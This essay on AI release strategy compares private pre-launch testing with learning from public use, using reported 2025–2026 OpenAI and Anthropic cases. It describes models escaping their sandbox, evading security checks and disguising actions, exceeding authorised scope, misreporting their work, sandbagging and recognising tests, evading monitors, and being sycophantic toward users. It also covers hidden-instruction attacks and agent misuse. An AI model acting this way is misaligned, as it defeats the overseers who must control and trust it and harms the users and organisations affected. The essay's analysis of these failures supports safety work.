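# When and how openly to release AI systems: private safety work before launch versus learning in public

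## What is decided when an AI system is released

Releasing an AI system means making all or part of it available to anyone outside the organisation that built it (the developer). The developer must first decide how long to spend finding and reducing harms in private, how much of the system to release, and to whom. Developers have argued about this since at least 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both holding back new models while critics pressed for their release.

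### Models, weights and services

An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them to calculate a reply to the text or image it receives. The rest of the system includes a chat window, filters for dangerous requests, account checks and limits on use.

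Outsiders can use a model in two basic ways. With service access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends requests through a website or an application programming interface (API) and gets back only the replies. With a download, the user gets a copy of the weights and runs the model on their own or rented machines. A model that anyone can download, run and modify has open weights.

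The difference matters most when something goes wrong. A developer that runs the service can block a user, tighten a filter or switch the model off for everyone. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation (Solaiman 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). A developer cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded. It can take the file off its own site and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which deters some new users, but existing copies keep working and the developer cannot see how they are used. Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, and people could then use the model without the hosted service.

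When people use a model through a service that the provider can withdraw, the provider may also change the model without notice. A downloaded copy stays the same, which helps researchers who want to repeat an experiment. A service can also reveal details that the provider has kept secret. Outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models using only queries to the API. Withdrawing a service does not undo what people have already done with it.

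### When, and how openly

A model goes through several stages before release, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in a 2024 podcast interview reported by The Decoder. Pre-training can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model, partly by having people score its outputs. After that, the model undergoes internal tests and outside checks. Deciding when to release it means deciding how much fine-tuning and testing to complete first, and how many rounds.

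In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra was ready for release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

Release is only one of the points at which a developer can delay an AI system. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed three separate delays. It had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for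 latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to the public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* applied the six weeks to pre-training, and the Scripps article treated the release pause as a separate matter. The pre-training reading is very likely right, in which case the release pause was to last until the classifiers improved and had no announced length.

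Openness concerns which parts of the system are released and to whom, and it is separate from timing. A developer could test in private for a year and then publish everything, or show a rough prototype to ten partners in its first week and never show it to anyone else. Arguments about timing therefore often fail when applied to openness. For example, if public use uncovers faults that testers miss, that is a reason to release early but not to publish weights. A hosted service is enough to collect the evidence, and it does so better than a download, because the developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. Conversely, nobody can recall a download, which is a reason for care with weights but does not affect the case for an early hosted trial.

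### Six levels of access

Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for download, describes the choice as a scale of six levels, rather than the "open versus closed" that people often use. The scale is based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may say that the system exists | Anthropic's "Model 2" (2026) |
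| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | Models that OpenAI and Anthropic give to selected partners first (2026) |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's API |
| Downloadable | The weights, without everything needed to rebuild the model | DeepSeek v3, Llama 3.1 405B |
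| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, by the research community BigScience (2022) |

The first example comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

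The second level, staged release, is a schedule, while the other five are amounts of access. A staged release moves through several of those amounts. Solaiman's chart counts GPT-2 as staged because of how its release started, although anyone can now download it. Developers still stage releases. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models first to select partners and slowing some releases.

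Separately from the level of release, the developer chooses whether to admit everybody or only approved people, a restriction Solaiman calls gating. Gating works tolerably for a service, since the developer can revoke an account. For downloads, she considers it unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers pass files to colleagues without the developer being able to tell. It still slows the spread.

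The more openly a system is released, the more outsiders can audit and study it, and the less control the developer has over its risks. Up to 2022, the most powerful language models, particularly those of large companies, tended to be relatively closed. That pattern has since loosened. Meta, for example, lets people download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model.

### Available models that few people can use

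A model that anyone may download can still be too expensive for most people to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware a user would need to run Llama 3.1 405B. At reduced numerical precision, the model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which at about $25,000 each come to $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the original precision, and with room for the longest inputs the model accepts, it needs twelve. The recommended set-up for DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, costs at least $256,000 in chips.

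Most people would therefore use even an open-weight model through somebody's service, and there the more open models are not always cheaper. In early 2025 a million tokens (word fragments) of input cost $5 on the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, $3 on the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 27 cents or less on the open-weight DeepSeek v3. These prices change quickly. Some reduced versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model are small enough to run on a personal computer, so people can use them without a service.

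Solaiman and colleagues say real access depends on "resourcing" (money and hardware), technical usability and utility. Technical usability includes whether there is a chat window or only a file and some code. Utility is what the system can do for a particular person. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 lists eight languages and DeepSeek's lists dozens, so a Swahili speaker gets more from DeepSeek's model whatever the licence terms are.

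Ease of use also helps people with bad intentions. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) cited the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working through his plan with ChatGPT. She attributed this to how easily a non-technical person can use the product. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat window can reach far more people, including harmful ones, than an open model that needs a rack of expensive chips. A system's place on the six-level scale is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will affect.

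### What a developer can share

A developer can share the system itself, information about it, or unfinished work. Developers share some of these without the others more often than talk of "openness" suggests.

Solaiman groups the parts of a release by what outsiders can do with them. Access to the model lets them query, adapt or study it. Training data, test results and records of how people collected and labelled the data let them analyse the model's risks. Training code, configuration settings and a detailed technical paper help them build a copy. Developers may withhold the material for risk analysis because of intellectual property, consent or privacy, and the material for replication because of competitors or misuse.

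A developer can publish useful information about a system without releasing it. Anthropic described Model 2 in a public risk report, although nobody outside the company could use the model. In the report, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Conversely, millions of people can use a product whose maker explains little about it. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever publish how they reached a release decision.

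Unfinished work includes draft rules for how a model should behave, test methods still in development, and known failures without a fix. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the example of the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and the trade-offs behind the rules. OpenAI publishes it and invites public comment for later versions. The company also shares sets of tests with other researchers and promises to "work in public" on the practical side of safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects that publishing safety techniques will let other companies adopt them, and that publishing detailed risk analyses will improve society's oversight of developers. A company can do all of this for a model it never releases. It should still choose carefully what to publish, because a published document, like a downloaded model, cannot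 be taken back.

### The work before release

Pre-release ethics work is everything a developer does before release to find, weigh and reduce harms. OpenAI and Solaiman between them describe most of it:

- choosing training data and recording where it came from and how people collected it;
- deciding what the model should and should not do, writing the rules down and training the model to follow them;
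- testing for dangerous abilities, starting from a threat model (an account of who might do what harm, and how) and repeating the tests as training goes on;
- red teaming, in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm;
- building safeguards around the model, such as content filters, rate limits, user accounts and monitoring;
- correcting faults, by retraining if necessary, and testing again;
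- writing the system card, a public report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards;
- deciding whether to launch, by criteria set beforehand.

According to Mathur, the legislation that Amodei proposes would require companies to assess risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, so release would no longer be the first formal checkpoint.

Much of the list depends on values, so engineering alone will not settle it. Stable Diffusion's safety filter mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through, which amounts to a judgement that sexual images are worse. Filters that block sensitive subjects can also exclude groups of people whose lives involve those subjects. Solaiman concludes that no system can be fully safe or unbiased for every group, and that there is no clear standard for when one is safe enough for broad release. If she is right, the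 work before release is never complete, and somebody has to decide when to stop.

### The main positions

One answer is to stop private safety work fairly soon and learn from early release. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems early and using what it learns from real-world use to make the next ones safer.

Others would hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough. Amodei holds a moderate form of this view. He rejects a halt to AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and he would let regulators block releases they judge too dangerous.

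A third camp wants developers to release everything they can, arguing that closed development lets a few rich companies control a powerful technology and choose whose values it reflects. Solaiman presents this argument alongside the risks of openness, and groups such as BigScience and EleutherAI have acted on it by publishing whole systems, including the training data.

The newest position is that developers should not withhold from the public the models they use internally. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow AI companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public use before a model may help to build its successor. He would also give developers time to build safeguards before those 90 days begin, which incorporates part of the "safety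 first" view. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated doing the opposite, which would mean no longer releasing future frontier models to the public and keeping them for internal use only.

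## What private testing and ethics work can find before release

Finishing safety work before outsiders see a model only makes sense if that work finds the faults that matter. It reliably finds some but has almost no chance of finding others, however careful the staff are. OpenAI's process, which it has described in detail, failed when the company launched an update in April 2025 and worked when the company shelved a model in September 2026.

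### From training data to launch decision

The work starts with the training data. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reduced the personal information in the data and used classifiers, programs that sort material into categories, to limit harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Filters like these check each document for content already defined as harmful, so they can't show what a model will be able to do after learning from millions of documents that are each harmless.

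Testers need written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to know what counts as a fault. For instance, OpenAI has stricter rules for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model on 3 September, includes test results for six of these subjects.

Training teaches the model to follow the rules. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can pick up any habit that raises its score, including unwanted ones, so training can create faults as well as remove them.

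Staff who monitor training can catch some problems before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

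Developers use capability tests to measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the level the company calls Critical, so the company had to strengthen its safeguards. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or the model may have underperformed.

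Red teaming tests whether a system's safeguards withstand attacks. OpenAI uses a fixed set of attack prompts written by other AI models, as well as attackers that adjust their approach after each reply. It took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to test whether GPT-6 Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only those it had trained on. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document for the model to read, up from 96.23%. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

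Outside testers use different tests and sometimes reach different conclusions. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Both results can be right because the testers put the model in different situations, but OpenAI's results alone would have given too favourable a picture.

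The developer then fixes what it can and tests again. Each fix changes the model, so earlier results may no longer hold. OpenAI therefore repeats attacks that worked in previous rounds to check that they now fail.

Finally, somebody has to decide which test results can stop a launch. In early 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used those results mainly to track progress. A launch could therefore go ahead even if testers found a serious problem of either kind.

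### Why rare failures escape

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the developer tests it in 10,000. If each test has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In this case the chance is about 9.5%, so the testers would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, it gives the dangerous answer about ten times a day.

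As a rule of thumb, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. The table applies this rule to three test sizes. The middle one is about the size of a simulation that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra.

| Tests without a failure | Chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in a million conversations |
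|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 54,000 | 42% | 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones and that the grader, often another program, recognises every failure. If the grader misses half the failures, the 9.5% falls to about 4.9%.

Testers are much more likely to find a rare failure when they know where to look. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns eating disorders and the model answers one in 100 of those dangerously, the failure rate across all conversations is one in 100,000. Running 500 tests on eating disorders alone would have a 99% chance of exposing the failure, while 10,000 random tests would have about a 10% chance.

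OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" consist of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, chosen because its existing models were not yet answering them well. Someone has to know that a subject is difficult before testing for it, and in this case the knowledge came from people using earlier models. Private testing of a new model therefore depends partly on the release of old ones. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic. The company can use them to learn whether a new model handles hard cases better than the last one did, but not how many users a day will get a bad answer.

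### Test conditions and real use

Tests also differ from real use in ways that repetition cannot correct. Some differences make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks on the model alone, without the filters and monitoring included in the finished product. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them. After running retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents were more dangerous in private testing than they would have been in the product.

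In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said his research shows that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict what they will do together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer may therefore test a single agent thoroughly but miss faults that appear in a product where hundreds of them work together.

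Developers can bring tests closer to actual use by basing them on real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. The new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than invented puzzles would provide, at least for coding. However, OpenAI's engineers are not typical users, and we can learn little from their coding tasks about how the model would treat a lonely teenager.

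### Models that recognise a test

Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, its score will be misleadingly good. The trade-press site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested GPT-6 Astra, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

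That figure does not mean the model cheated in 41.1% of cases. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. OpenAI measures metagaming from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that down. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

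A model might also do worse on a test on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without detection. According to Transformer, a news site that covers AI, OpenAI admitted that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks. That is one researcher's suspicion, and OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Still, the findings show that the model can hide its abilities, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks them.

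*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He also noticed that testers disagreed about its biological abilities. OpenAI's tests pointed to little progress since GPT-6 Astra, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio, another outside group, found a mixture of gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the groups may also have measured different skills. Rerunning the same tests can't settle the question, because a model that recognised a test once will probably recognise it again.

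### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT replied with sayings that celebrated hunger.

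OpenAI gave two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, from 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison 2025).

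In the second account, OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

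The update then went through the normal review. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. An A/B test is already a small release, since these users are outside the company. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and researchers at the company were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

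OpenAI trusted good metrics over the vague unease of experienced staff, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

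OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat behavioural faults, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models early, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

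Sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to see it within a weekend, so the rare-failure calculation does not explain this case. A few hundred test conversations would have contained plenty of it. OpenAI lacked a test that measured sycophancy and a rule that let the testers' unease stop the launch. A longer A/B test on the same measures might only have collected more thumbs-up ratings.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

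In September 2026 the process did stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could handle complex tasks with less human help, to ChatGPT and Codex in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it would not. OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the newspaper that the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

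In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It did not always report its actions accurately. These problems arose partly because the model was more persistent. OpenAI had reduced what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

The public learned much less about this model than about GPT-4o. According to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not say which. The two may be among the tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which cover both kinds of fault, such as whether the model obeys warnings and whether it deceives users about its coding. In Science Media Centre's collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly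 defined scope and authorisation. Baronchelli added that outsiders could not tell from the information released how likely the model was to cause harm.

Even the model's status was unclear at first. Beaumont reported a delay, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reported a cancellation. OpenAI did cancel the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

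The case is good evidence that private testing can catch a serious behavioural fault before it reaches the public. OpenAI was better placed to do this than in April 2025, because it had tests for deception and for overstepping limits, and a summer of incidents had given it good reason to take those tests seriously. It could also compare the model with a predecessor only a few weeks old, which is easier than working out how often either would fail in public. OpenAI had used deception results mainly to track progress in 2025, but in 2026 they helped to stop a launch. Barez welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

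### What extra weeks add

Baronchelli compared the decision to a carmaker's, arguing that nobody would ask whether to sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. This comparison is a strong argument for waiting when the developer knows about a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It helps much less when the developer knows of no fault and has to decide how long to keep looking for one.

Another month of private testing is useful if staff write tests for subjects they had neglected, bring in outsiders with different methods, or follow up a tester's hunch. Some faults also take time to appear. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o case points to one, a habit of agreeing with everything, which may please a user at first but harm them within a month. Limited use inside the company can help too. OpenAI says that its internal use of GPT-6 Astra shaped the safeguards for the public version.

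Developers learn little from repeating a test once a model scores close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI has dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models do too well on them. Repeating a test can also mislead developers if they train the model to pass it. Barez warned that better performance on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily mean the cause is gone, and he wants evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere.

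OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Before the launch, OpenAI found that the new model had become easier to trick into giving harmful help, and made it more cautious about high-risk requests. thezvi judges that this partly solved the problem. On most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. That is very close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Without the scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault had become much smaller or OpenAI had accepted more of it.

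## What public use reveals, and who bears the cost

Private testers look for failures they have thought of, in conversations they have written or collected, so at some point a developer has to watch other people use the system. OpenAI argues for doing this early, an approach called iterative deployment. Its argument combines three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other two.

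### Three claims for early use

The most familiar claim is that real use exposes failures nobody predicted. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot foresee every way people will use or abuse a system. The company had just spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, so it wasn't arguing for skipping tests. Anyone can check the claim by comparing what developers found after launch with what their tests had shown beforehand.

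OpenAI also claims that society adapts better to small steps than to one large one. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argues that if such systems arrive gradually, people and governments have time to understand them, adjust the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low".

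Iterative deployment only works if the steps are small. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks it works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Trager doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks that several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, may already have been jumps. He adds that ChatGPT's release set off a rush of spending on language models. If so, the launch gave society practice in adapting to AI but also made the next steps come sooner. We can't tell which effect was larger, because we can't observe the years since 2022 without ChatGPT.

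Finally, OpenAI claims that people who have used a system can judge it better. It said in 2023 that iterative deployment had brought people into the debate more effectively than if they had lacked "firsthand experience with these tools". That is plausible. A politician who has caught a chatbot inventing a source has learned something a briefing paper might not have conveyed. But experience mostly teaches people about common behaviour. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations, someone who has had 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of having seen the failure. People are also poor judges of faults they enjoy, and users who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seemed to like it.

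By 2025 OpenAI was making the argument more strongly. It wrote that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on that condition, because by OpenAI's own account, if AI advances in sudden jumps, safety lessons come from treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant.

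The claims justify different amounts of access. A few thousand users may be enough to expose a common failure, but society can't adapt to a system unless many more people have it.

### The learning loop

A launch teaches the developer very little unless somebody is collecting the lessons. A developer that is serious about learning from use repeats a cycle:

1. It gives a limited group access, on terms that let it withdraw the system.
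2. It monitors use through automatic classifiers, staff reviews and users' complaints.
3. It sorts the incidents, discarding false alarms, separating faults in the model from deliberate misuse, and ranking what remains by severity.
4. It turns the serious incidents into tests that the current model fails.
5. It changes the model or its safeguards until the tests pass, and checks that nothing else has got worse.
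6. It widens access and starts again, since new users will do new things.

The size of the group in the first step largely determines how much harm the developer causes while it learns. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial group that has 100,000 conversations a day needs about three days to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The general public, with a million conversations a day, needs about seven hours. If the developer then takes another week to understand and fix the fault, the trial will have produced about ten dangerous answers and the public launch about 73. Starting with the trial group therefore delays the fix by less than three days and avoids most of the harm.

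The calculation assumes that the monitors recognise the failure and that the trial group resembles the public. If only teenagers trigger the failure and the trial includes only software engineers, the trial will miss it no matter how long it runs.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one complete cycle. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

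Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. During one task, OpenAI had told it to post results only on an internal channel, but the public instructions for the task asked participants to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the environment meant to isolate it from the outside, then followed the public instructions. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised its actions when a security check blocked it. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the check.

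OpenAI's existing tests had captured none of this. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, and a model can reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

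This is better evidence that OpenAI found problems than that it fixed them. OpenAI published no counts, it tested the safeguards on incidents it already knew about, and the model might not misbehave the same way on a second run. In the same month, the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so what it learned in one setting had not made its models safe in all others.

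OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment. But the users worked for OpenAI, and the company could watch the sessions and switch the model off without affecting customers. The case therefore supports limited exposure much more directly than a public launch. Someone who favours long private testing could even count it as a success for that approach.

But the effects spread beyond the company. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public contribution, but other participants had already seen it and used its method. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. Nobody was hurt and the method was good, but OpenAI could not withdraw it.

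### What developers learned from millions of users

A company's staff are a poor sample of the public. OpenAI and academic economists studied about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that roughly 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work and only about 4% of messages were about programming. Health is a much bigger subject than a software company might have guessed. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

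In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Staff could have predicted before launch that some users would be in crisis, but they couldn't have learned how many from private tests. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own way of detecting such conversations, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress.

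Public use also revealed that OpenAI's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, which the company admitted in August 2025. Testers who rely on short exchanges would miss this, just as OpenAI's later tests missed what its long-running model did after hours of work.

Reports of deliberate misuse are another source of evidence. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations. Three months later it reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organisations, using Claude for most of the work. The attackers had posed as a security firm and divided the operation into tasks that looked innocent. Red teamers already knew this technique, but they could not have known that somebody was using it against real targets, or that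 Claude's tendency to overstate its findings would hinder the attackers.

Evidence from use can be reassuring too. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most of the malicious users it had caught were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new offensive abilities. But developers can only report the misuse they detect.

### Launches withdrawn within days

Some launches have exposed faults almost immediately. In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter. Users soon had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company said it had tested Tay under a range of conditions but had overlooked this kind of coordinated attack. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific literature. Scientists quickly showed that it wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding text that was false, and Meta withdrew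 it after three days.

In both cases public use exposed the system's faults, as its supporters say it does, and the developer could still switch the system off. But neither company probably needed a public launch to find those faults. A few dozen hostile users would probably have broken Tay, and a handful of sceptical scientists could have found Galactica's fabrications in an afternoon. When a fault is this common, a small trial reveals it about as quickly as a launch, with much less embarrassment and harm.

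### Did users agree to this?

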